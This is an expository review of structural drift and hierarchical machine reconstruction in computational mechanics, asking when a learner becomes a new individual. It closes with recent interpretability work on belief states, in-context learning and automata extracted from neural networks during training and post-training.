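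Crutchfield and Whalen's explanation is that memory in a process increases the variation between generations. In the Golden Mean Process, only the symbols emitted from A carry information about p. At p = 0.5, about 667 of every 1,000 symbols come from A, so the variance of the estimate is 1.5 times that for a fair coin's bias. If p drifted to 0 or 1 with this larger variance and the states never merged, stasis would take about 950 generations on average, compared with 1,386 for the coin. Chains that do jump also enter the Biased Coin subspace well away from the middle, the starting point from which stasis takes longest. For a chain that enters with a 0.11 share of 0s, Kimura and Ohta's theory gives about 690 further generations, half as many as for a fair coin.

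The likely ending depends on the starting value of p. None of the simulated chains that started below about 0.3 ended as the Alternating Process. That ending became more frequent as the starting value rose, and above about 0.6 the chains that reached it accounted for most of the average time to stasis.

The total time is the sum of the times a chain spends in each subspace it passes through. The time in each one depends only on the chain's probabilities when it enters. The merger happens at about the same p wherever the chain started, so the time after the merger is also about the same. A coin that descends from a Golden Mean machine drifts exactly like a coin with the same bias whose ancestors were all coins, because its machine contains no trace of its ancestry.

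### Chains that can gain states

Inferring a machine from scratch in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Crutchfield and Whalen also devised a shortcut that starts with the previous generation's machine and tests possible changes to it.

1. To see whether the machine should gain a state, the algorithm clones a randomly chosen state and redirects some of the transitions that led to the original so that they lead to the clone. So far the process is the same, since the two states make identical forecasts.
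2. It adds random noise to the probabilities of the clone's outgoing transitions, so that the clone now behaves a little differently.
3. It calculates how probable the new sample is under the old machine and under the enlarged one, and keeps whichever makes the sample more probable. If that is the old machine, the algorithm re-estimates its probabilities from the sample.
4. If some transition has become very rare, the algorithm tries merging every pair of states. A smaller machine seldom fits a sample as well as a larger one, so here the comparison includes a penalty for size.

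The penalty comes from the Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical score for choosing between models. In the version for finite samples, a machine with k adjustable probabilities that gives the sample a probability of L scores

2k − 2 ln L + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

and the machine with the lowest score wins.

Crutchfield and Whalen report that the shortcut behaves qualitatively like full inference. They used it to run chains from the Golden Mean Process with and without the cloning step. The published plots show 30 chains with samples of 1,000 symbols, whereas the preprint showed 100 chains made by full inference. Without cloning, every chain ended in a cycle of length 1 (the Fixed Coin) or 2 (the Alternating Process). With cloning, some machines grew to eight or more states, and chains also ended in cycles of length 3 to 6.

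So drift can add structure as well as remove it, though the chains still ended in stasis. Once a machine repeats a fixed cycle, it gives its sample a probability of 1, apart from the choice of starting point, and a clone can't improve on that.

With the shortcut, the student also starts from the teacher's own machine and edits it, whereas with full inference it receives only a sample. The shortcut is therefore closer to retraining an existing model, though the drift looks much the same with either method.

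### Whether a jump could mark a new individual

Subspace jumps are the most natural candidates in such a series for the start of a new individual. They are discrete, so nobody has to decide how much drift is enough to make one, and many are hard to reverse. Crutchfield and Whalen compare the resulting pattern to punctuated equilibrium, the idea that species change little for long periods and then change quickly.

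They also interpret a jump as a change in what the symbols mean, whereas drift within a subspace keeps their meaning constant. The causal states are the contexts in which an observer interprets each symbol. In written English, for example, a space never follows another space. The Golden Mean machine describes this rule if 0 stands for a space and 1 for any letter. A letter is certain after a space, but after another letter it is informative, because a space could have come instead. Both contexts remain as long as p stays between 0 and 1. Once the states merge, there is only one context, and a letter after a space is no different from any other letter.

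"Constant" here describes the contexts, but the amount of meaning varies within the Golden Mean subspace. Crutchfield and Whalen take C as the total semantic content, and C rises with p. The later measure by Crutchfield and Jurgens depends on the probability of the state a symbol leads to. By that measure, a 0 carries 1.585 bits of meaning at p = 0.5 and 3.459 bits at p = 0.1.

Even if a jump changes what the symbols mean, it doesn't follow that a new individual has appeared. A person who learns to read music acquires new contexts for marks on a page and remains the same person. Crutchfield and Whalen don't claim that a jump produces a new individual. Their theory is about what happens to structure, and they leave open how reversible and how predictable jumps are.

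Using jumps as a criterion of identity would also be a problem in practice, because where the Golden Mean states merge depends on the significance level of the learner's test, which was 0.01 in the preprint's simulations. From the same sample, a learner with one significance level could infer two states and a learner with another could infer only one. The jump is still a real event, since the learner's machine determines what the next sample looks like. But it would be odd for an individual's survival to depend on a small change to a statistical test.

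The case that ends in the Alternating Process is unclear for another reason. The last step removes the transition from A back to itself, so the topology has changed by the definition of a jump. Yet Crutchfield and Whalen treat the Alternating Process as the end point of the Golden Mean curve and say that this route visits only one subspace. The last step would therefore produce a new individual under a criterion based on topology, but not under one based on their curves.

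The most serious problem is that jumps don't coincide with the changes of learner in the chain. A chain of coins may run for more than a thousand generations without a jump. If only a jump made a new individual, all those teachers and students would be one individual. The criterion would also wrongly count a single learner as two individuals if it retrained on its own samples and its machine lost a state, unless there is some independent reason to say that the original learner has ceased to exist.

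### Many learners or one

Suppose a laboratory runs the loop on one computer for ten generations, overwriting the model each time. A second laboratory uses ten computers, each of which infers one machine, sends a sample to the next and is then scrapped. If both laboratories start with the same machine and use the same random numbers, they obtain the same ten samples and the same ten machines. Most people would say the first laboratory had one learner and the second had ten. Someone who identifies a learner with its model might count ten in both. The series of machines gives no reason to prefer either answer.

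Crutchfield and Whalen mostly describe a chain of different learners, teacher and student. But they also apply the theory to a single "adaptive system which learns structure by sampling its past organization", and they need no new mathematics to do so. The formula that Griffiths and Kalish use for the step between generations shows why. The probability that a learner adopts hypothesis i when the previous one held hypothesis j is

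q(i, j) = Σ P(learner infers i from sample d) · P(hypothesis j generates d),

where the sum runs over all possible samples d. It contains a rule for learning and a rule for producing samples, and has no term for who applies them.

Ferdinand and Perfors (2020), in *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, make the same point about Bayesian learners. If all the agents share the same prior, the analysis is the same for a chain of different agents as for one agent that learns from its own earlier output. People differ in their priors, so Ferdinand and Perfors expected the two kinds of chain to behave differently in practice.

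In their experiments, participants learned which of two made-up words applied to each of ten seashells that differed only in colour. After 30 training trials they labelled all ten shells without feedback. In one condition, these labels became the training material for the next participant. In the other, they became the training material for the same participant's next round, though participants didn't know this. A chain ended when two successive sets of labels were identical, or after eight rounds for a single participant.

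There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label the shells. In the first experiment, the single-person chains visited 19.2 per cent of them and the many-person chains 8.8 per cent. A second experiment, with different colours, gave 18.6 and 8.3 per cent. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because there were 90 single-person chains and only 45 many-person chains. Ferdinand and Perfors also measured the variety of the labellings using an entropy estimate that adjusts for the unequal numbers. The single-person chains were still more varied, clearly in the first experiment and less clearly in the second. They also produced more complicated labellings, with more switches between the two words along the colour scale.

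An observer with enough such records could make a fair guess about which chains had involved several people, but the guess would rest on differences in people's priors. The observer would therefore mistake a chain of learners with identical priors for a single person, and could mistake a single person whose habits of learning changed between rounds for several people.

Memory can also distinguish a single learner from a chain of learners. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared people who recalled the same list of words several times with chains in which each person learned the list from the previous person's recall. The single participants remembered about as many of the original words at the end as at the start, while the chains lost many of them. This is probably because single participants can still draw on their memory of the original list, whereas the next person in a chain has only what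 the last one recalled.

This suggests a test for structural drift. If only the sample passes between generations, earlier machines don't help to predict the next one once the current machine is known:

P(next machine | current machine and all earlier ones) = P(next machine | current machine).

If an observer of many chains finds that earlier machines help predict the next one, some information is being passed on besides the latest sample. A single learner that remembers its old samples would produce this result, but so would a series of different learners that each give their old samples to the next. A single learner that erases everything except its latest sample would look the same as a series of different learners that pass on only their latest sample.

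## Hierarchical machine reconstruction: when a learner changes the kind of model it uses

Every learner in a chain of structural drift infers a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and no other memory. The number of states can rise or fall from one generation to the next, but the learners never try another kind of model. In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), Crutchfield proposes that a learner should move to another model class when no finite automaton is large enough for what it observes. He calls this step innovation and compares it to the appearance of a new species, which makes it the closest thing in computational mechanics to an account of when a learner becomes something else.

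### Why the kind of model matters

In the 1994 paper, an agent with limited data, memory and time builds a model of its environment from a stream of measurements. The model should be small and leave little unexplained. Pursuing either aim alone gives absurd results, since the smallest model captures no regularities and a model without errors can be as long as the data. A common compromise is to minimise the sum of the model's size and its error.

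Crutchfield objects that a model's size depends on its language. For example, a finite automaton that checks whether every opening bracket has a matching closing one needs a separate state for each number of brackets that can be open at once. It needs 101 states to handle up to 100 open brackets. An automaton with a stack adds a symbol to the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket, which works for any number of open brackets.

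The problem had come up in the 1980s, when Crutchfield and a colleague tried to recover a system's equations of motion from recorded data. Crutchfield recalls in the 2017 history that the method worked well when they happened to choose a suitable mathematical form for the equations, but otherwise failed without indicating where to look for a better one.

Computation theory already had a catalogue of model classes, which differ mainly in their memory. A stack gives access only to its newest item, and a queue only to its oldest. A counter holds a number. A Turing machine can read and write anywhere on an unlimited tape.

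### From data to trees to automata

Crutchfield's procedure starts with the weakest class and moves up only when it has to.

1. Treat the data as a model of themselves. This is level 0.
2. Go up one level and build a model there, by grouping the parts of the lower model that have the same possible futures.
3. Estimate a series of more and more accurate models at this level.
4. If their size grows without limit, go back to step 2.
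5. If their size stays finite, stop.

Level 1 is a tree whose paths are the strings of a given length that occur in the data. Level 2 groups points in the tree into the states of a finite automaton. Level 3 groups the states of automata and adds rules for rewriting strings.

| Level | Model | Alternating Process | Golden Mean Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Data | As long as the record | As long as the record |
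| 1 | Tree | 2 paths at any depth | 8 paths at depth 4, 144 at depth 10 |
| 2 | Finite automaton | Not needed | 2 states |

The paper's full definition of an epsilon-machine is the "minimal model at the least computationally powerful level yielding a finite description". Taken literally, this makes the Alternating Process's epsilon-machine a tree with two paths, because the procedure stops at that tree. The 2017 history uses the usual definition, which is based on causal states and allows infinitely many of them.

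### When a learner should innovate

An agent can only hold a model up to a certain size, which Crutchfield calls its capacity. It should innovate when its model's complexity approaches that capacity. If it doesn't, some regular part of its environment will always look random to it. Crutchfield adds that the agent may survive anyway, since houseflies and humans live in the same environment.

To detect the need for a new class, the paper defines an innovation rate. As models at one level become more accurate, their states split into finer ones. The innovation rate is the information gained in going from one model to the next more accurate one. In terms of the complexity C of two successive models,

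innovation rate = C(finer model) − C(coarser model),

in the limit of ever more accurate models. If the rate is above zero, C grows without limit, and the agent will run out of capacity at some level of accuracy. For the Golden Mean Process, the rate is zero because its two states never need to split.

### The logistic map at the onset of chaos

Crutchfield's main example is the logistic map, a formula that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next:

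next x = r · x · (1 − x).

The constant r lies between 0 and 4. The learner sees only a 1 when x is above one half and a 0 otherwise.

For some values of r, the numbers settle on a single value. As r rises, they settle into a cycle of two values, then four, then eight. The doublings come closer and closer together and accumulate at the onset of chaos, which is at r = 3.5699456718695445 according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Complexity Lab 4*. *Queues, Stacks, and Transcendentality at the Transition to Chaos* (Moore and Lakdawala, 1998) lists the symbols of the successive cycles as 1, 10, 1011, 10111010 and so on. Replacing every 1 with 10 and every 0 with 11 turns each cycle into the next. The sequence at the onset of chaos is the limit of these replacements, and it never repeats.

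A finite automaton can only approximate this sequence. If we divide the sequence into blocks of four symbols, every block starts with 101, and the fourth symbol is 1 in two thirds of the blocks and 0 in the rest. A machine with four states can track the position within a block, so it predicts three of every four symbols with certainty. Blocks of 2, 8 or 16 symbols are also uncertain only in their last symbol. Whatever the block length, that symbol has one value in two thirds of the blocks and the other value in the rest, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty per block.

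| States | C (bits) | Apparent randomness (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.115 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0009 |

The true entropy rate is zero, but no machine in the table reaches it. Doubling the number of states adds one bit to C and halves the apparent randomness. So if each model in the series halves the error of the one before, the innovation rate is one bit per step.

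Crutchfield inferred machines from simulated sequences instead of constructing them by hand. One of them, from a 1989 paper by Crutchfield and Karl Young, has 47 states, and the number of states grows without limit as the learner considers longer strings. Grassberger's *Comment on "Inferring Statistical Complexity"* (2017) disputes that paper's machine for strings of up to 16 symbols. The argument for innovation doesn't depend on that machine, however, because Moore and Lakdawala also find that a complete machine needs infinitely many states. They credit Grassberger with noticing this first.

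### The finite machine that replaces the infinite one

Many of the 47 states have only one outgoing transition and form chains. Crutchfield replaces each chain with the string it produces, and the remaining states follow a regular pattern. The way this pattern grows in more accurate machines suggests a new kind of model, with a few states and two string registers, A and B. At each update, the new A is two copies of the old B, and the new B is the old B followed by the old A.

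| Updates | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 3 | 10111011 | 10111010 |

Register B runs through the cycles of the logistic map, so a machine with a few states and two rewriting rules can replace one with infinitely many states. But the strings double in length at each update, while the logistic map produces its symbols one at a time. Crutchfield therefore also gives an equivalent machine, a nested stack automaton, that produces single symbols. It can start a new stack inside an existing one, but must finish with the inner stack before returning to the higher levels of the outer one.

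These machines have finitely many states and rules, but their registers and stacks can grow without limit, so innovation makes the description finite but not the memory. Likewise, one state, two counters and the coin learner's formula can replace its infinitely many states (k, n).

### A new class because of a new instrument

A learner may also need a new model class because of how it measures its environment. Crutchfield shows this with a process that has two hidden states, A and B, and moves to either one with probability 1/2 at every step. To an observer who could see the states, the process would be equivalent to flipping a fair coin, and a one-state model would be enough.

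The learner sees only symbols. It sees a 0 when the process moves from B to A, and a 1 after any other move. Two 0s never occur in a row, as in the Golden Mean Process, but the probabilities are different. After a 0 the process must be in A. After n further 1s, the odds of A to B are 1 to n, so

P(next symbol is 0) = n / (2(n + 1)).

This probability starts at 0 and rises to 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 as n grows, approaching 1/2 without reaching it. Each value of n is therefore a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many. Adding a counter that goes up by one at every 1 and resets at every 0 reduces the model to a single state.

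The test for innovation is also ambiguous for this process. The state with n 1s has a probability of (n + 1)/2ⁿ⁺², which gives a C of about 2.71 bits. The number of states diverges while C stays finite, so the innovation rate goes to zero if it is measured as a difference in C. Crutchfield says this case calls for innovation because of the number of states, but a learner that measured its model by C and had a capacity of three bits would never reach its threshold.

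The learner's environment here is as simple as a coin. With a better sensor, the learner would never have needed a counter, so a learner can change model class even when its environment hasn't changed.

### Innovation and the origin of species

Crutchfield distinguishes innovation from the ordinary improvement of a model. He describes an agent as developing when it refines its model within one class while the statistics of its environment hold roughly steady. Innovation, which he calls "the computational equivalent of speciation", usually leads to a more powerful class, but he says it need not.

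The last part of the paper extends the comparison to a population of agents, each of which is part of the others' environment. A species is a temporary fixed point of the evolutionary dynamic, a pattern of behaviour that persists for a while as the population evolves. The paper calls these fixed points hyperbolic, meaning stable against some disturbances and unstable against others. Each species corresponds to a niche, a set of regularities in the environment that some agents have discovered and built into their models. When some agents innovate, the population can split into groups with different computational abilities.

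Crutchfield offers this as a hypothesis about evolution. The paper doesn't simulate such a population, and its examples of innovation all concern one data stream and one modeller.

### Whether innovation makes a new individual

Speciation concerns kinds, and a species normally has many members. Two learners that share a model class can therefore still be numerically distinct individuals, as can two that share an epsilon-machine.

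It is less obvious that a learner can survive a change of class. In biology, a new species arises when a population changes over many generations, and an animal stays in one species for life. A single learner in Crutchfield's procedure, however, goes through several classes. At the onset of chaos it goes from data to trees, then to finite automata, then to stack automata. If every new class made a new individual, four individuals would have taken part in modelling one sequence. Even a learner that ends with the two-state Golden Mean machine has passed through two earlier levels, so it would have ceased to exist twice during ordinary inference.

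Crutchfield's descriptions imply that the agent survives the change of model, because they describe one agent giving up its old assumptions and acquiring a new notion of state. The paper's definition of emergence likewise describes one process whose way of handling information changes until it can perform a more powerful kind of computation.

A learner's capacity affects when it takes even the larger steps, such as the one from finite automata to stacks. Suppose two learners model the onset of chaos with the machines in the table above, one with a capacity of 5 bits and the other with 10. The smaller learner reaches its limit at 32 states and the larger one at 1,024. If only these larger steps created a new individual, giving the smaller learner more memory would delay that change, even though nothing else about the learner was different.

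An outside observer may also not need to change model class when the learner does. Any physical learner has limited memory, so its stack has a finite number of possible contents, and the observer could in principle treat each as a state. A stack with room for 100 binary symbols, for example, has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ possible contents. One enormous finite automaton could then describe the learner both before and after it starts using the stack.

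A learner that innovates is more like a student who stops memorising a multiplication table and learns to multiply than like one student being replaced by another. It builds its new states by grouping the old ones, and its series of old models serves as the data for the new model. A learner that gets from 47 states to two registers in this way has understood something about its own earlier attempts. The best argument for treating innovation as a new beginning instead is that it changes what the learner counts as a state and so, as with a subspace jump, what its measurements mean.

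### More than one class can fit

There is not always a single least powerful level because, as Crutchfield stresses, the classes are only partially ordered. Some classes can describe everything that certain others can and more, but for many pairs, neither class can describe everything the other can. For the same reason, the paper rejects a single score that combines a model's level with its size.

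Several classes of model can give a finite description of the onset of chaos. Crutchfield and Young, in *Computation at the Onset of Chaos*, report that neither finite automata nor context-free grammars, which correspond to automata with a single ordinary stack, can describe it. Moore and Lakdawala prove a similar result for the full set of symbol sequences that the map can produce there, including symbols produced before the map settles down. They describe this set using a nested stack, two ordinary stacks, and a single queue, each of which is sufficient on its own.

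The queue machine has five states and takes one step for each symbol it reads. It keeps the current cycle, such as 1011, in the queue. It compares each new symbol with the one at the front of the queue, then moves the front symbol to the back so that the cycle repeats. If the input differs only at the last symbol of the cycle, the machine starts to replace every 1 in the queue with 10 and every 0 with 11, which gives the next cycle. A mismatch anywhere else means the logistic map could not have produced the sequence.

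Moore and Lakdawala conclude that the system's memory is more like a queue than a stack, because one queue is enough and one ordinary stack is not. Crutchfield's nested stack is also correct, so two learners could model the same environment equally well, one with a nested stack and the other with a queue. A learner that switched from the nested stack to the queue would change its model class but not its predictions. Anyone who wanted to use model classes to define even just kinds of learner would have to say whether this switch counts as a change of kind.

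### What the 1994 theory leaves to chance and to later work

Grouping old states into new ones is mechanical, but it doesn't supply everything the new class needs. The learner also has to invent registers and rewriting rules for the logistic map, and a counter that resets for the process with hidden states.

Cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change by the same local rule, provide another example. In rule 18, a cell becomes 1 only if it is 0 and exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The resulting patterns look disordered but contain regions in which every second cell is 0 and the rest are random. The boundaries between these regions wander at random and annihilate each other when they meet. A description in terms of boundaries is finite, but the modeller first has to think of treating boundaries as objects. For rule 54, Crutchfield suspects that even a description in terms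 of such moving objects may not be finite.

Nobody has a complete list of computational elements to try, so Crutchfield concludes that every innovation involves some "undetermined discovery". The grouping step narrows the search and shows where a random guess would be most useful. Two learners with the same data and capacity could therefore innovate differently, and the theory wouldn't determine which had chosen correctly.

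A learner also can't be certain that it needs to innovate, because the test refers to an infinite series of models. For example, just before the onset of chaos, the logistic map can follow a cycle of 1,024 symbols. Every string of up to 1,024 symbols from this cycle also occurs at the onset of chaos, so a learner that has seen only 1,024 symbols can't tell whether its models will stop growing. It can use the capacity threshold to decide when to act, but it may then give up on a class that would have worked with a little more memory.

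No agent in the paper carries out the procedure by itself, which is the most important gap for a theory of learners. Crutchfield says the examples put the analyst in the agent's position. The next step would be "to fold hierarchical ε-machine reconstruction into the system itself", so that innovation became part of the agent's own dynamics. He proposes the name "evolutionary mechanics" for the study of such systems.

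### The Santa Fe project on the dynamics of learning

From June 2000 to December 2005, Crutchfield led a project at the Santa Fe Institute that tried to take this step. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored the project, and *The Dynamics of Learning and the Emergence of Distributed Adaptation* (Crutchfield, 2006) reports the results. One aim was to build the learning algorithm into a dynamical system, so that part of the system's long-run behaviour would be a model of the signals it receives.

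The project's models of groups of agents contain learners of this kind, each an epsilon-transducer that changes its structure as it reads its input. The 2006 report describes each one as a single learner however much its structure changes, and doesn't address whether it remains the same individual.

The report says that such a learner requires a formal definition of adaptation. The group explored two starting points, one based on statistical complexity and the other on Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly small differences grow. A definition of adaptation would help judge how well a learner keeps up with its environment, but it wouldn't be a criterion of identity, because a learner can adapt badly and survive, and a replacement can be better adapted than the learner it replaces.

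The project also developed a theory of learners that are too small for their environment. The more structure the environment has beyond what a learner can store or represent, the more random it looks to the learner. For example, a learner without memory can only model the Golden Mean Process at p = 0.5 as a coin that gives 0 a third of the time. It estimates the randomness at 0.918 bits per symbol, although the true value is 0.667.

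Progress on changes of model class was more modest. The report lists three transitions for which researchers had worked out how to innovate:

- from finite-state machines to nested stack automata;
- from finite to infinite stochastic machines;
- from cellular automata to cellular transducers.

The report says that the remaining task was "reduced to coding up an algorithm", but gives no results from running one. In the project's experiments, small robot vehicles learned to follow walls and avoid collisions without anyone programming these behaviours. The report doesn't describe any robot that changed its model class.

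### Later judgements and Crutchfield's reply

When the project started, researchers in computational mechanics had barely begun to explain how natural systems compute. On his 1999 notebook page, Shalizi calls that part of the subject "still almost entirely programmatic" and says that only formal systems, such as the logistic map and cellular automata, had been studied in detail.

Grassberger's *Some comments on computational mechanics, complexity measures, and all that* (2017) says that inferring this kind of complexity from measured data, rather than calculating it for a known model, is very difficult and still unsolved. In a note added in 2018, Grassberger says that an incorrect machine for the onset of chaos had been on Crutchfield's homepage for nearly 20 years. *On three papers by Jurgens & Crutchfield* (2024) repeats the complaint about inference, except for a paper by Strelioff and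 Crutchfield, which it says treats only extremely simple models. Grassberger also claims priority for several of the main ideas, so the dispute is partly about credit. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023), a review without that stake, agrees that there is no general-purpose way to construct an epsilon-machine.

Crutchfield replied to the first of these criticisms in the 2017 history, arguing that newer methods have made most of them moot and that the early papers were never meant as statistical inference in the modern sense. For real data he recommends Bayesian structural inference, which calculates how probable it is that each machine in a list of candidates produced the data. He reports that this works well even with very little data.

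In the reply, Crutchfield also admits that causal-state splitting, the algorithm the Santa Fe project had developed, often produces more and more states as the amount of data grows. He traces this to one step that can multiply the number of states exponentially. This weakness matters for innovation because the model of a learner using the algorithm could grow without limit, leading the learner to move to a new class when the old one was adequate.

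Bayesian structural inference avoids that problem, but the learner chooses the best machine from a list of candidates fixed in advance, so it can't invent a class that isn't on the list. The method therefore answers much of the complaint about estimation but doesn't solve the problem that innovation was supposed to solve. Crutchfield says that a fully automated science, which would build its theories from raw data, "remains a challenge".

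## What has been measured in neural networks as they learn

Crutchfield wanted a learner to build its own model of its data, without an analyst, and a neural network does this. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and researchers can pause training at any point to examine the network. Since 2024, several groups have used computational mechanics to do this. Most of them study transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

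### Belief states in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of a process they had chosen, so they knew the correct model. The process, Mess3, moves at random among three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each move.

An observer who knows such a process but sees only its symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities make up a belief state. The odds of 1 to n in the earlier example with hidden states A and B were a belief state of this kind. Each new symbol x updates the belief:

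new P(j) = Σ P(i) · P(x and move to j | i) / P(x),

where the sum runs over the old hidden states i. The belief states that keep recurring correspond to the causal states of the epsilon-machine. For Mess3, each one is a point in a triangle, and together the points form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief state for every input and recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction. They used linear regression to find weighted sums of the 64 activations in the final layer that approximated the belief states. These sums reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a distance of about 0.02 in the triangle. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved.

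A second process emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in the corresponding distances inside the network, while differences in next-symbol probabilities explained 31 per cent. The network therefore kept distinctions that mattered only for later symbols, as causal states do. Shai and colleagues found these distinctions only when they combined the activations of all layers. *What Arranges Features in Activation Space?* reports similar results for several types of recurrent network, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a state forward.

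The machine in these experiments describes the source of the data, as the network represents it. *Beliefs in feedback* studied a transformer that had learned to predict two interacting agents, and found a separate belief state for each agent in its activations. When the researchers replaced one of these with a belief state from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to those implied by the new belief state. Since both agents were part of the data, the results concern the network's model of them, not the machine that describes the network's own behaviour.

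### In-context learning

A language model's predictions often improve as it reads a longer prompt, although its weights stay fixed. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that this improvement, called in-context learning, follows from training a network to predict the next symbol. Such training reduces the average error at every position in a sequence. The lowest possible average error at a position is the entropy of the next symbol given all the symbols before it. In a stationary process, that entropy can't rise as the context grows, and it falls whenever the extra context is informative. If a network reaches this minimum at every position, its average error must follow the same pattern.

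For the Golden Mean Process with p = 0.5, the minimum prediction error is 0.918 bits for the first symbol and 0.667 bits for every later one, because one symbol is enough to identify the causal state. For the Even Process, uncertainty about the state can last much longer, and the minimum falls exponentially. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on both processes, and the measured errors converged to these theoretical minimums during training.

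They also trained networks on sequences from a collection of biased coins, with one coin per sequence. The network has to work out which coin produced the sequence. With very many coins and evenly spread biases, the best prediction for heads after k heads in n tosses approaches (k + 1)/(n + 2), as for the earlier coin learner. The remaining excess uncertainty is about 0.72/n bits, so it halves whenever the number of tosses doubles.

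More context can also make predictions worse for a while. Suppose the coins land heads with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and the network receives tosses of the fair one. It first predicts that the probability of heads is 1/2, with an average error of 1 bit. After one head, the best prediction rises to 7/12, and the average error for the fair coin rises to 1.020 bits. Further tosses eventually bring the error back to 1 bit.

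All of this learning is movement between the states of one machine. The prompt determines the state, and clearing the prompt returns the network to its start state.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens in ordinary language models. Six models were given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

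A high R² is weak evidence in this setting, because activations from sequences with little or no memory also gave surprisingly high values for most types of process. Interventions provide better evidence. When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief state into the activations, the next prediction shifted towards the one that belief implied. They couldn't establish whether the insertion also affected predictions further ahead. The models' final predictions were also imperfect. Qwen3.5-9B typically did about as well as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

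Balcells and colleagues suggest that the models simultaneously infer which process produced the letters and which hidden state that process is in. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* derives a matching picture for data from many sources, in which each source has its own set of belief states, scaled by how strongly the context supports that source. If this is right, an observer who examined only the end of each prompt would find different machines after different prompts, even with the same weights. Those machines would be parts of a larger machine that covers all the sources.

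### Following one network through training

Training changes the weights, so it can change the machine. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 small transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used. The error in the belief states fell smoothly, roughly as a power law. In another network, trained for 100 million steps, the error fell for about the first 30 million, then rose and seemed to level off.

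Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a representation slightly different from the correct belief states, because a transformer of finite size can't express those states exactly. The network might pass close to them before settling. A simple mathematical model of this idea predicted the levelling-off but didn't match the measured curve in detail.

These measurements compare every checkpoint (a saved version of the network) with the same target, the belief states of the source. A large error early in training shows that the network doesn't represent those belief states well yet, but it doesn't show which machine the network has instead.

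One experiment by Riechers and colleagues does suggest a change of machine. The training text came from two sources, one about a Mr. Dursley and the other about a Mr. Wonka. During training, the network learned to use a name from earlier in the text to predict the next name, and its error curves had a bump typical of this change in language models. Its model had apparently begun to separate two groups of pasts that it had treated alike. But Riechers and colleagues inferred this from prediction errors and didn't extract a machine before and after the change.

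### Automata extracted during training

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, come closest to measuring a sequence of machines for one network. They trained a recurrent network on all strings of up to ten symbols to classify each string by whether it had an odd or even number of 1s.

At each epoch, or pass through the data, they extracted a finite automaton from the network. They followed the activations after every possible string and treated two strings as leading to the same state if they produced the same activations. The automaton changed in three stages:

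1. At first it had few states and its outputs were random.
2. It grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each string in the training data.
3. Once the training error reached zero, states merged until the automaton was finite. The network then gave correct answers for strings of up to 10,000 symbols, the longest that van Rossem and Saxe tried.

This resembles Crutchfield's route from data to a tree to a finite automaton. The merging also followed his rule for grouping points in a tree, though no analyst imposed that rule on the network. Van Rossem and Saxe counted 103,460 pairs of activation patterns that merged, and in every pair, the two patterns required the same outputs for all later inputs. Their explanation is that the network is continuous, so the fastest way to reduce the error is sometimes to move one pattern towards a nearby one that already gives the right answers.

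The final automaton had many more states than the two the task needs, but removing the redundant states left exactly two. The number of states in an extracted automaton can therefore change while the network's behaviour stays the same. An earlier study, *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), also found that extracted automata tended to shrink with further training.

These automata are deterministic, so they resemble epsilon-transducers with the probabilities removed. The method doesn't carry over easily to transformers. In a transformer trained on a different task, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden activations, but they did find merging in the attention patterns, which control how the network combines information from different positions.

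*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) instead describes training itself with one fixed machine. It fits a hidden Markov model to measurements from many training runs and assigns each checkpoint to one of the model's states. A network moves between these states as its weights change, much as the coin learner moved between its pairs (k, n).

No published study appears to have reconstructed a sequence of epsilon-machines for one network, either during its first training or during later retraining. In principle, researchers could freeze the weights at each checkpoint, generate a long sample from the network and infer a machine from it. They would still have to distinguish real changes between machines from sampling error.

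### What retraining does to an existing model

Language models usually undergo post-training, a second stage that teaches them to give useful answers instead of merely predicting text. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied what this does to belief states that a network has already learned. In their main experiments, the hidden state of the source had two parts, and the correct answer depended on only one of them. The network needed both parts for prediction, but post-training rewarded it only for using the first. Li and colleagues distinguish three things that can happen to information about the other part:

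- Erased: regression can no longer recover it from the activations.
- Rerouted: it is still in the activations but no longer affects the network's decisions.
- Rescaled: it still affects decisions, but accounts for less of the variation in the activations.

The outcome depended on the method of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trained the network on examples of correct answers, most of the information stayed in the activations, and the network still used it to predict the next symbol. However, its effect on decisions fell to 15 per cent of the original level. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original network earned the same reward and left the effect on decisions unchanged.

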